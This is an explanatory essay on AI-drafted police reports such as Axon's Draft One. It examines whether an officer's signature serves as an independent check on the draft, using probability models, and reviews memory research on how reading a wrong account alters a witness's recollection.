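# When Witnesses Sign AI-Drafted Accounts of What They Saw

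## How an officer comes to sign a report that software drafted

A police report is an officer's written account of an incident, including who was there, what people said and did, what the officer noticed and why the officer acted. Officers have traditionally written these reports themselves, from memory and notes, often hours after the event. Since 2024, a growing number of US police departments have let software write the first version. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera, and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a narrative called the AI draft. The officer, called the signer, then edits the draft and signs it as their own account.

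The best-known product of this kind is Draft One, which Axon unveiled in April 2024. Axon is the Arizona company that makes the Taser and dominates the American market for body cameras. A few months later, *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) named two start-ups with similar products, Policereports.ai and Truleo. By early 2025, 326 police agencies were piloting Draft One, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a description of the system written largely by Axon's own staff. The software appeals to agencies because it could save officers time. Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) gives an estimate that writing reports takes up 30 to 40% of the average patrol officer's shift.

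### From the recording to the signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (revised May 2026) describes the current workflow. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically, and speech recognition software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording ends.

First the officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the officer supplies these facts so that the model does not have to predict them, and that they are not used to write the text. Draft One uses them to restrict which reports it will draft. By default it excludes felonies and incidents that ended in an arrest, though a department can lift both restrictions. Departments set different limits from the start. In 2024 Oklahoma City used the tool only for minor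 incidents without arrests, while Lafayette, Indiana, let its officers use it on any case.

If the department has switched the option on, the officer next reaches a screen for additional details. The software analyses the transcript and generates questions about details the transcript may lack, which Axon (2025) lists as location, reasons for a stop and visual cues. The officer can type or dictate answers, add free notes, or skip the screen. The officer can therefore put something down from memory before reading the draft, but this opportunity is limited because the questions come from the transcript and Axon does not store what the officer types or dictates here. The audit log records only whether the officer supplied anything. Departments can also allow officers to generate a draft from such notes alone, with no recording.

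The model then writes the draft, by default in the first person ("I did this") and at a length the officer chooses, from about 200 words to as many as 800. Sergeant Matt Gilmore of the Oklahoma City police told Murphy and O'Brien about a search with a police dog that had lasted nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, and the software drafted it in eight seconds.

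Where the transcript lacks something a report needs, the model leaves a bracketed prompt marked INSERT, and the officer cannot submit the report until every prompt is gone. Kulkarni and colleagues present this as a way to make officers read the draft and give them an occasion to change other things in it. But officers can quickly delete the prompts instead of answering them, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out after examining police records and Axon's manuals in 2025.

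While editing, the officer can have the video and the transcript open beside the text if their permissions allow it. By default, a new user role lets people read transcripts and use Draft One but not play the footage. Departments can switch on two further checks. One plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. The other requires or recommends that the officer edit a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40%, and moving words around counts towards it. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, conceding that most agencies did not want the planted errors. These errors test only whether someone has read the draft, and a person who was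 never at the scene could remove them.

Finally, the officer signs by typing their name under a statement. In Axon's default wording, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, affirms that they reviewed the report in detail and made any necessary edits, and states that they believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and are willing to testify. Departments can change the wording, and an officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature. In Axon's own records system, the signed report then goes to a supervisor. Anyone can later compare it with the original AI draft only if a retention setting, which is off by default, was turned on. Axon added this setting in response to new disclosure laws.

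The word "recollection" in that statement means the officer is affirming that the report matches a memory, which nobody else can inspect, not that it matches the recording, which other people could check.

### The recording, the draft and the officer's memory

Three sources lie behind the signed report, and they hold different things.

The recording preserves exact words and their order, including words that the officer missed or forgot. Gilmore's draft mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had said aloud but Gilmore did not remember hearing. A recording also has gaps. Stanley notes that what it captures depends on the camera's angle, the light, the microphone's placement and when someone started recording.

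An officer may remember things that no body camera captures, such as a smell, the feel of an object through cloth, or a gesture outside the frame. The officer may also remember whether the person seemed hostile or meek, frightened or bold, and their own reason for acting, which may decide whether a search was lawful. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q3 2025 Update* (2025) lists three things an officer might add to the audio: visual and sensory observations, information that arrived after the event, and the rationale for decisions. But memory fades, and later information can alter it.

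The AI draft is a different sort of source, because the model did not witness anything. It works from the transcript and whatever the officer has entered, and it adds order, grammar and phrasing. Any factual statement in the draft that has no basis in the recording or the officer's own contribution is an inference or a mistake. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that background noise distorts the transcripts and that the software may assign one speaker's words to another when people talk over each other. The language model can also misread a correct transcript. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" to show that they are listening, which a draft might present as agreement or even as a confession.

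The software does not analyse the video, which matters because the video would let it describe movements that nobody mentioned. Axon experimented with computer vision for this purpose, but Smith told Murphy and O'Brien that the results were not ready, and described some of them as insensitive though not "overtly racist". The Axon product page still advertises "Audio-only input", and Axon (2026), a 24 October press release for a new camera with far more processing power for AI, again describes Draft One as turning body-camera audio into report drafts. The officer can watch the video while editing the draft.

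A gesture therefore gets into the AI draft only if someone speaks about it, the officer adds it, or the model infers it. Axon advises officers at the scene to say aloud what they observe and decide, repeat back what people tell them, and translate out loud. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) that officers now say what they observe aloud when they arrive, and that this makes reports more accurate. This is plausible, because a remark made at the scene comes before any draft and records the officer's perception while it is fresh. But an officer who is struggling with someone or giving orders is unlikely to also describe the position of a hand, and Axon itself advises officers to narrate only "as able and as appropriate".

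Stanley draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts. The recording and the officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence, and a report that merely rehashes the recording leaves only the recording and a summary of it. This objection applies only partly to an officer who adds real observations to the draft, but it applies fully to each sentence the officer leaves as the model wrote it. Signing such a sentence can be awkward even when it is right. The colour of Gilmore's car was on the recording and belonged in the report, but an officer who signed the sentence about it under today's default statement would be affirming that they recalled something they did not.

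### Who relies on the report, and on the review

Supervisors read reports partly to find out whether officers understand the legal limits on stops, searches and arrests. The law professor Andrew Ferguson argues, in a point Stanley takes up, that having to write down their reasons disciplines officers by reminding them that their power has limits. Prosecutors use the report to decide what to charge. In minor cases it is often the only account, apart from the defendant's, that prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges have when they deal with charges, plea bargains and sentences. Ferguson told Murphy and O'Brien that it is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, and that it helps determine whether an officer's suspicion justified taking away someone's liberty. A serious case will usually have more evidence, such as other witnesses and the footage, so it depends less on the report, but a mistake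 in the report can do the defendant far more harm.

Unlike these readers, the signer was at the scene, which is one reason vendors and police departments present the signer's review as the safeguard. Axon, which calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop", grants that the technology is not infallible but says an officer must review and sign off on every report. Its newsletter lists these sign-offs among the features that keep AI support "human-verified". Ron Wiles, who directs the Michigan Association of Chiefs of Police, is much warier of the technology but also looks to the officer's review. He told the Daily Press that AI makes errors, so the officer has to vet the report properly.

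The other reason is that a language model cannot take an oath and answer questions in court as a witness can. Smith said that prosecutors never want an officer on the stand to say "The AI wrote that, I didn't". The signature guards against this by making the officer answerable for every sentence, no matter who or what wrote it.

An officer can be fully answerable for a sentence without ever having compared it with what they remember. Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages Draft One at Axon, told Police Magazine that the company wanted "enough friction points" to stop officers from breezing through. The required steps do create some friction, because the officer must fill in or delete the prompts and type a name. But the software cannot detect whether the officer also thinks back to the event.

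### A stop at night

The following incident is invented. Shortly before midnight, an officer stops a man on foot behind a closed shop. The man is standing so close that the camera on the officer's chest records little more than a dark jacket. His right hand moves toward his waistband. The officer catches his wrist before the hand gets there and says "Don't reach in your waistband". The officer then pats him down for weapons, and nobody says anything more about the hand.

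Two hours and two calls later, the officer opens the AI draft. The model has reported the command as something the man did, and the draft now contains the sentence "The man reached into his waistband." No INSERT prompt stands beside it, because nothing in the sentence appears to be missing. The officer saw the man reach *toward* his waistband, not into it. A judge deciding whether the officer had good grounds for the search could well treat the two differently, since a hand inside a waistband may already be on a weapon and a hand moving toward one may be about to pull up a pair of trousers. The footage will not show which happened.

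The officer answers the prompts, corrects a street name, reads the draft to the end and leaves the sentence about the waistband unchanged. The officer then types their name under the statement that the report represents their recollection.

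## What makes a signer an independent check

A judge who reads "The man reached into his waistband" above an officer's signature may well believe that both the recording, which the software used to draft the sentence, and the officer's memory support it. The officer's memory is a second source only if the officer checked the sentence against their memory of the man's hand before leaving it in. If the officer just read the sentence, noticed nothing odd and moved on, the judge has counted the recording twice, and can't tell this from the signed page.

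### Independence, given the truth

An independent check is a second source whose errors do not come from the errors of the source it checks. In probability terms, the signer is an independent check on a detail if, given the truth about that detail, an error in the draft does not make the signer any more likely to be wrong about it.

The definition has to take the truth as fixed because two good witnesses will agree most of the time anyway, having seen the same thing. What matters is whether anything else ties their reports together. The philosopher Erik Olsson gives the standard condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Let E1 be one witness's report that A happened and E2 the other's. Reading the upright line as "given", the two reports are independent if

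P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).

Once we know whether A happened, hearing the first witness tells us nothing more about what the second will say. The fact "screens off" each report from the other. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two testimonies can be independent in a looser sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. If the crime screens them off from each other, two testimonies raise the probability of guilt above what either could alone.

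The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why such agreement can be strong evidence even when the witnesses are poor. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so two of them are unlikely to tell the same one by chance. This argument is weaker for a detail with only two possible values. If the hand went either into the waistband or toward it, and the draft and the officer are both wrong, they will always make the same mistake.

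Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers what happens when the second source follows the first. A guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing, however many there are. Goldman shows that the following need not be total. Suppose X believes a claim H and Y agrees. The strength of the combined evidence is the likelihood ratio for X's belief, multiplied by

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

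If Y agrees with X just as often when H is false as when it is true, this factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, whether Y agrees 80% of the time or 40%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Any factor above 1 adds some evidence, and a signer who consults memory even now and then will raise it above 1. A reader of the report needs to know how far above 1 it is.

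### Being there, reading closely and being answerable

Other qualities in a signer are valuable too, and easy to mistake for independence.

A signer needs competence to check an account, and the officer has it from being at the scene. Olsson proved that two independent reports that are each worthless alone are still worthless together. A stranger who guessed where the hand went, without seeing the draft, would be independent, but the guess would be useless. An officer who saw the hand clearly but signs without thinking about what they saw contributes no more than the stranger.

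Diligence is harder to separate from independence. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett considers a similar problem, in which Chad copies Beth's answer on a logic exam. Chad's answer seems to add nothing to Beth's. Jennifer Lackey objects that this depends on how Chad copied. If he double-checked the answer before adopting it, his agreement counts for something. This is probably the best argument for the officer's review, since the officer is supposed to double-check the draft in the same way. Barnett accepts much of the objection, but proposes that Chad's agreement adds nothing if an outsider could have known in advance that he would agree.

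On that test, it matters what a careful reader checks the draft against. An officer could read the draft twice, looking for bad grammar, missing facts and departures from the transcript, and pass the waistband sentence each time. The sentence is grammatical and complete, and the transcript contains the words "reach" and "waistband". Only a comparison with the officer's own memory of the hand could have led to a different result.

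Accountability gives the officer a reason to be careful, because a false report can end a career, and it may prompt some officers to think back to what they saw. But it can also lead officers to defer to the draft. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) relays a suggestion that forensic experts drift toward what they have heard about a case because they want to be right, which requires no malice or partisanship. An officer who thinks the software's record of what was said is more accurate than their own memory has the same motive to let the draft stand, and the prospect of punishment for errors strengthens it.

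### What an endorsement is worth

A small model shows how much depends on the signer's habits. All the numbers in it are assumed, and nobody has measured them for police reports. Take details with two possible values, such as "into" or "toward". The draft is right about 90% of them. The officer's unaided memory is right about 85%, written *m*, whether or not the draft is. With probability *c* the signer defers, which means accepting the draft's version without using memory. Otherwise the signer reports what they remember, endorsing the draft's version if it matches and objecting if it does not. Then

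P(endorse | draft right) = c + (1 − c)m

P(endorse | draft wrong) = c + (1 − c)(1 − m).

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, or Goldman's factor, which measures how much an endorsement should raise a reader's confidence. Before anyone signs, the odds that a detail is right are 9 to 1. An endorsement from a signer who never defers multiplies those odds by 5.67, raising them to 51 to 1.

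| Signer defers on | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Chance that an endorsed detail is true | Draft errors that survive, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| no details (*c* = 0) | 5.67 | 98.1% | 1.5 |
| half (*c* = 0.5) | 1.61 | 93.5% | 5.75 |
| four in five (*c* = 0.8) | 1.17 | 91.3% | 8.3 |

At *c* = 0.8, the signature barely changes the reader's confidence from the 90% they could have had by trusting the draft. It also does poorly on Barnett's test, because an outsider who predicted for each detail that the officer would endorse it would be right about 96% of the time.

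The reader of a report does not know *c*. A prosecutor who assumes that the officer checked everything against memory will expect about 2 in 100 endorsed details to be false. If the officer deferred on four in five, almost 9 in 100 are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar mistake called correlation neglect, which is treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. For example, a doctor may count a test result twice because they don't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes it into account. In the paper's model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, people who make this mistake decide worse with the AI's advice than without it, even though the advice contains information. Unlike the doctor, the prosecutor has no observations of their own, but they count the draft twice in the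 same way.

### Why an objection keeps its value

Deference does much less harm to an objection. A signer objects only when they have used their memory and it conflicts with the draft, so

P(object | draft wrong) = (1 − c)m

P(object | draft right) = (1 − c)(1 − m).

The term (1 − *c*) cancels when we divide, leaving *m*/(1 − *m*), or 5.67, for any signer who does not defer on everything. In this model, deference therefore makes objections rarer but no less informative. A signer who never defers objects to 22 details in every 100, compared with about 4 for one who defers on four in five.

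An officer's objection is a good reason to check the footage, but it doesn't prove the draft wrong. Because the draft had a 90% chance of being right beforehand, it still has about a 61% chance after the objection.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, find a similar asymmetry under different assumptions. In their example, two experts investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert errs 20% of the time when working alone. Reading the other's report first halves an expert's error rate if that report is correct and doubles it if it is wrong. If both experts report sabotage, its probability rises to 94% when they worked independently, but only to 90% when one had read the other's report. If they disagree, the probability stays at 50% when they worked independently, but rises to 60% when the expert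 reporting sabotage had read the other's report. Dependence makes the objection more informative here because an expert who has read a correct report will rarely contradict it. The equivalent for a signer would be a draft that, when correct, helps the signer remember, which the simple model leaves out. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove that such advantages can arise when reports conflict.

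People do not find this intuitive. In the 2018 experiment, 200 Americans judged which version of the crash story gave more support for sabotage, and each answer was scored against that person's own estimates of the experts' error rates. Forty-six percent answered correctly when the reports agreed, and 36% did when they conflicted, which is about what guessing among the three options would produce. Judges and jurors may do better, but there is little reason to assume they would instinctively give an officer's silence less weight than an officer's correction.

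### Deference and contamination

So far we have assumed that the officer's memory stays intact, whether or not the officer uses it. But reading the draft might also change the memory, an effect called contamination. Suppose reading the draft overwrites a share *k* of the memories that conflict with it, whether the draft is right or wrong. Even a signer who never defers will then endorse more of the draft's errors. With *k* = 0.3, the signer endorses 89.5% of the details the draft has right and 40.5% of those it has wrong. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement falls from 5.67 to about 2.2. The ratio for an objection stays at 5.67, because contamination removes the same share of correct and mistaken objections.

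In this model, if one officer defers to the draft on 30% of details and the draft overwrites another officer's conflicting memories 30% of the time, their signed reports will have the same pattern of errors. About four in ten of the draft's errors will survive in each case. Comparing drafts with signed reports therefore can't show which officer is which.

Questioning reveals the difference. A defence lawyer might ask the officer to put the report aside and describe where the hand went. The officer who deferred still has the original memory, apart from ordinary forgetting, and may answer that it went toward the waistband. If questioning reached every detail, the surviving errors would fall from about four in ten to 1.5 in ten. The officer with the contaminated memory will sincerely describe a hand going into the waistband, so questioning will not uncover the error, and the answer will sound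 like fresh confirmation of the report. Experiments with eyewitnesses give good reason to expect some contamination, and other experiments show that editors defer to drafts, so the model should include both.

### Why one merged text wastes the check

With these numbers, a signer who always overrules the draft when memory disagrees makes the report less accurate. Out of 100 details, they correct 8.5 of the draft's errors and introduce 13.5 of their own, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A signer who defers to the draft on four in five details produces a more accurate text, at 89%, but their signature is less informative.

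Forensic scientists call this tension the criminalist's paradox. Gebharter and Sikorski illustrate it with a fingerprint analyst whose own examination slightly favors a match. A colleague then mentions that the DNA did not match. Because DNA analysis is usually more reliable, the analyst reasonably takes it into account and reports "no match". The court now has two results that point to innocence, but the fingerprint result is largely based on the DNA result. If the analyst had reported the fingerprints alone, the court would have seen a conflict and might have asked for more tests. Most forensic scientists conclude that the analyst should ignore the DNA result and let the court combine the evidence.

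The same reasoning favours keeping two accounts of a police stop. If the officer's unaided account and the AI draft are kept side by side, they agree on 78% of details, and 98.1% of those are right. The disagreements show which other 22% need checking. Only the draft is right on 13.5% of all details, and only the officer on 8.5%, so neither account should be preferred automatically. If a second witness, also independent and 85% accurate, settled every disagreement, the final account would be 95.2% accurate. Merging the two accounts into one signed text removes the list of disagreements and, with it, the benefit of independence. Both accounts have to stay visible, but by default Draft One keeps neither the original draft nor the officer's notes.

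Evidence from other fields suggests that a person and an AI can be more accurate judging separately than when the person sees the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. It compared two procedures. In one, people saw an AI's advice before making their final decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and if they disagreed, a second person, also without advice, broke the tie. The separate procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases.

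But the gain came entirely from cases when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the separate procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI and the two outvoted the first person, who had been correct. This is a serious drawback for anyone mainly worried about errors in the draft. By then, though, the separate judgments have already exposed the disagreement, which suggests settling disputed details with footage or physical evidence where possible, and keeping the officer's version on file whichever version is accepted.

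### Where the model is too simple

Officers remember some details better than others, and may be nearly certain why they stopped someone but have only a vague idea of the car's colour. If they defer to the draft only where their memory is no better than chance, they are no less useful as a check. An officer who can tell strong memories from weak ones will therefore do better than the table suggests. An officer who defers because a sentence reads smoothly could do worse, if the model tends to write smooth sentences where it has filled a gap.

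An officer can also make the same error as the draft because both errors have the same cause. On a loud street, the noise that garbles the recording may make the officer mishear the same words. At night behind a closed shop, the officer may assume that a hand near a waistband is reaching for a weapon, and the language model's draft may describe it that way too. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes shared evidence, as in the first case, and shared background, as in the second, from direct communication between sources, because each needs a different model even when the reports look alike. Suppose the noise behind three in ten draft errors also misled the officer. An officer who had never seen the draft would then agree with about 40% of its errors, as many as in the contamination example, so having the officer write an account before reading the draft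 would not help.

Even a modest correlation between errors matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million cases. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 cases, and with 0.5, about once in 66. Berger and colleagues found correlated errors in real judgments too. When the AI and the first person disagreed, the unaided tiebreaker was right 71% of the time if the AI was right but only 47% if the AI was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone.

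The largest gap is that nobody knows *c* or *k* for officers at work. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's first judgment matches an AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. They can measure reliance only where the two differ, and for that they need a record of the first judgment. An officer who opens a draft before writing anything leaves no such record. If officers left 96% of details unchanged, they might be deferring on four in five details, as in the last row of the table, or they might equally be checking every detail, with a draft and a memory each right 98% of the time.

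## How reading a wrong account changes what a witness remembers

For fifty years, psychologists have studied how inaccurate accounts of an event affect people's memory of it, though not in officers who sign AI drafts. They show people an event, then give them an account of it that contains mistakes, and test what they remember. People who read the mistakes usually report the event less accurately than people who did not. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

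### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the best-known experiments. In one of them, 195 students watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun turns at a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions. One question mentioned the sign in passing, and for 100 of the students it mentioned the wrong one. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen from each pair. Of those whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. Guessing would have produced about 50%.

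Part of that gap exists because the correct question helped people. The last experiment in the series avoids this problem and is also closer to reading a draft. Eighty people saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description, supposedly written by someone who had looked at the slides for much longer. The description contained some errors, such as a shovel against a tree where the slide showed a pair of skis. People picked the right slide 70.8% of the time when the description left the detail out, and 55.3% of the time when it got the detail wrong.

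For an officer, the event is the stop and the later account is the AI draft. The officer takes the first memory test within minutes, when deciding whether to sign the draft, and may take another months later in court.

### Overwriting, gap-filling and trust

Psychologists agree that the scores drop but have argued since the 1980s about why. Take the officer who saw a hand move toward a waistband, read "The man reached into his waistband" and later testified that the hand went in. The sentence may have overwritten the memory. The officer may instead never have noticed exactly where the hand stopped and filled the gap from the draft, or may still remember the hand outside the waistband but trust the draft more.

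These explanations have different consequences for the signature. Good questioning can expose an officer's deference to a draft they trusted, but not contamination, where the draft has overwritten the memory. An officer who used the draft to fill a gap in memory had nothing to check the sentence against, so even a conscientious endorsement of it would be worthless.

Loftus and her co-authors tried to rule out two of the explanations. To test whether people were trusting the questionnaire over their own memory, they told 90 people after the experiment that the questionnaire might have named the wrong sign, and asked them to report both the sign they had seen and the sign it had mentioned. Of the 17 who had read the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two (12%) got both answers right, so few seemed to have been knowingly going along with the questionnaire. To test whether people had failed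 to store the sign in the first place, the researchers asked another 90 people to draw the scene straight after the slides. Forty-five percent drew or named the correct sign, so at least that many had stored it, but the other 55% may not have.

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza showed how much people who don't remember the original detail can affect the results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 40 people in 100 remember the skis. If the description never mentioned the detail, the other 60 guess and 30 of them are right, for a total of 70 correct answers. If the description mentioned a shovel, the 40 who remember the skis still answer correctly, but half of the other 60 might recall reading about a shovel and choose it. The remaining 30 guess and 15 are right, for a total of 55. These scores nearly match those in the skis experiment, even though nobody's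 memory of the skis has changed in this example.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the misleading answer from the test. If the slides showed a can of Coke and the later text mentioned 7-Up, the usual test offered Coke or 7-Up, but theirs offered Coke or Sunkist. People who never noticed the can had to guess, whatever they had read. If reading about 7-Up had destroyed memories of Coke, misled people would still have done worse than people who weren't misled. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2021), which surveys the dispute, reports that misled people did no worse.

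The modified test is strong evidence that the wrong detail does not completely overwrite the original memory, but it can't detect someone who has come to believe they saw 7-Up, because 7-Up is not among the answers. In later experiments with the same kind of test, misled people answered just as accurately as others but more slowly, which suggests that the wrong detail interferes with the right one without erasing it. *Editing misleading information from memory* (1983) supports this view. Its participants could still recover the original facts when they were clearly warned, 45 minutes after reading the text, that it contained a few inaccuracies.

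Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from trust. Szpitalak and Polczyk describe experiments in which, after the researchers explained the procedure, many misled people could correctly say what they had seen and what they had read. In other experiments, some people gave the text's version even when they could look at both sources while answering. This last result conflicts with the low figure in 1978, but that figure comes from only 17 people.

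The best recent evidence is *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), a replication that Loftus co-authored. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a second session, received statements by supposed other witnesses. Statements that named the wrong traffic sign again reduced accuracy. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers and let people bet points according to their confidence, so that anyone who remembered the right sign had a reason to report it. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so it comes partly from trust or a wish to please the experimenter and partly from memory.

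A third experiment presented the misleading account before the event, and the effect disappeared. This result fits better with the idea that a later account blocks or replaces an earlier memory than with the idea that the two memories compete and the more active one wins. Competition should have led some people to answer from the wrong account in either order. Wiechert and colleagues caution, however, that the change of order itself may have caused the result. For signers, the most likely conclusion is that both *c* and *k* in the earlier model are above zero, and that some memories the draft displaces can still be recovered for a while, though a plain question in court months later may not recover them.

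### How a sentence comes to feel like a memory

Most researchers now explain the memory part of the effect by source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from. Memories do not reliably include their source, so people infer it from qualities such as how vivid the memory is and what else they recall from the same moment. They make mistakes when a detail they read later has the qualities of one they saw.

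This could happen with a police report. The officer knows the doorway, the dark jacket and the man's face, and will probably picture them while reading the sentence about the waistband. The next time they recall the stop, the officer may picture the same man in the same doorway with his hand inside his waistband. The officer may still have the original memory of the hand stopping short, but will not search for it if the first picture seems good enough.

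A witness can avoid this change in memory by noticing that the account conflicts with what they saw. Memory researchers call this discrepancy detection, and hold that memories are more likely to change when people do not notice the conflict immediately. Noticing it can even strengthen the original memory, if the person later remembers that the two versions differed. But some people notice the conflict and conclude that they must have been mistaken.

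The waistband error is hard to notice because the two versions differ by one preposition. The squirrel spies that Draft One can plant in a draft are easier to notice because they conflict with common sense.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person does worse than about 77% of the people who read nothing misleading. But the effects vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. The paper suggests that the misinformation effect may be a family of related phenomena. We can't use an average across such varied experiments to predict how often an officer will absorb an error from a draft, so the conditions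 matter more than the average.

**Delay.** In the largest of the 1978 experiments, with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied when people read the misleading question. Of those who read it straight after the slides, 46% later chose the right sign, compared with 31.5% of those who read it just before the test, up to a week after the slides. By then, the memory of the slides had probably faded, while the wrong sign was still fresh. An earlier experiment by others, using passages about famous people, had found the opposite pattern, and Loftus and colleagues could not explain why.

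An officer who opens the draft at the end of a shift and signs it a few minutes later is in the same position as the students who did worst. Fast drafting could help in this respect, because officers have a better chance of noticing a mistake if they read the draft minutes after the stop. But they may well wait until after several calls and review all their drafts in one sitting.

Delay also affected confidence. Students were generally surer of their right answers than their wrong ones, but after a late misleading question they were surer of the wrong ones. If a witness read about a detail shortly before testifying, a confident answer in court is therefore weak evidence that the detail came from the event.

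**Weak encoding.** People can't compare a text with something they barely took in. In *Taking the law into your hands* (Kalis, Dargue and Sweller, 2025), 93 students watched a person perform a series of actions, then answered questions accompanied by accurate or misleading gestures. Students told beforehand to pay attention remembered more and were misled less often. An officer at a stop pays attention mostly to possible danger and may take in little else.

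The meta-analysis appears to show the opposite, since the effect was larger in studies where people given no misinformation scored higher. This is probably because a wrong account can't lower accuracy much in a study where everyone is already close to guessing. The finding does not imply that a person's clearest memories are the most vulnerable.

**Stress and tiredness.** *The history of an idea*, a review of the field by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), describes military personnel who went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation in a training exercise. Wrong information given afterwards misled some of them about the details and even about who the interrogator was. This is evidence against the claim that training or a dramatic event protects memory, although their ordeal was far more intense than most police stops. The review also reports that people who had gone without sleep when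 they saw a staged crime later formed more false memories, which is relevant to officers on night shifts. But in some experiments, stress that began after the event made people less susceptible to misinformation, so an officer's agitation in the hour after a struggle won't necessarily make a wrong draft more likely to mislead them.

According to the same review, people who encountered a false detail three times accepted it more often than people who encountered it once, especially if it came in different forms. An officer who signs the waistband sentence may reread it before a hearing and then hear a prosecutor read it aloud. By the time a defence lawyer asks about the hand, the officer may have encountered the error several times, each time in a document they signed.

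Szpitalak and Polczyk tried to make people rely less on a misleading text by raising their confidence in their memory. In the first of three experiments, 213 secondary-school pupils heard a recording about education reforms and then read a summary of it. Some pupils received a summary with ten altered details. Pupils who wrote down their greatest achievements and were praised for their memory repeated fewer of the errors. Their greater confidence in their memory, rather than in themselves generally, accounted for the improvement.

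Using an AI draft could have the opposite effect. Each time a draft supplies a correct detail that the officer had missed or forgotten, like the car's colour in Sergeant Gilmore's report, the officer has good reason to trust the recording over their memory. That trust is justified for words spoken near the microphone, but not for what someone did with their hand, which the microphone could not pick up. The draft presents both kinds of detail in the same confident prose.

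The fifty-year meta-analysis found that warning people after they have read misinformation significantly reduces its effect. Blank and Launay (2014) pooled earlier studies of such warnings in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* and found that, on average, the warnings more than halved the effect. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) concludes from this literature that warnings rarely remove the effect completely.

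Warnings may also help witnesses tell similar events apart, which police officers have to do more often than most. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four surveillance videos with the same basic story but different details, then gave them misinformation about one video, in some cases taken from the others. A later warning made people less likely to accept the false details in a recognition test. An officer who has made four stops in a night could likewise accept a false sentence in a draft about one stop because it fits another.

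These warnings told people that a particular account they had just read might contain errors. Officers who receive the same notice with every draft may stop treating it as a warning, because nearly all the drafts turn out to be mostly accurate.

### An experiment with an AI-written police report

One experiment comes much closer to police work than the others. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people received an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report of the incident that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened.

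The wrong report significantly impaired their memory and changed how they viewed the incident. The effect was stronger among people who identified strongly with the police. Officers presumably identify with the police more than most members of the public do, but the result may not apply to them straightforwardly. For a member of the public, identifying with the police may mean trusting whoever produced the report. An officer who reads a draft of their own report knows that no colleague wrote it, and knows from experience how reports go wrong.

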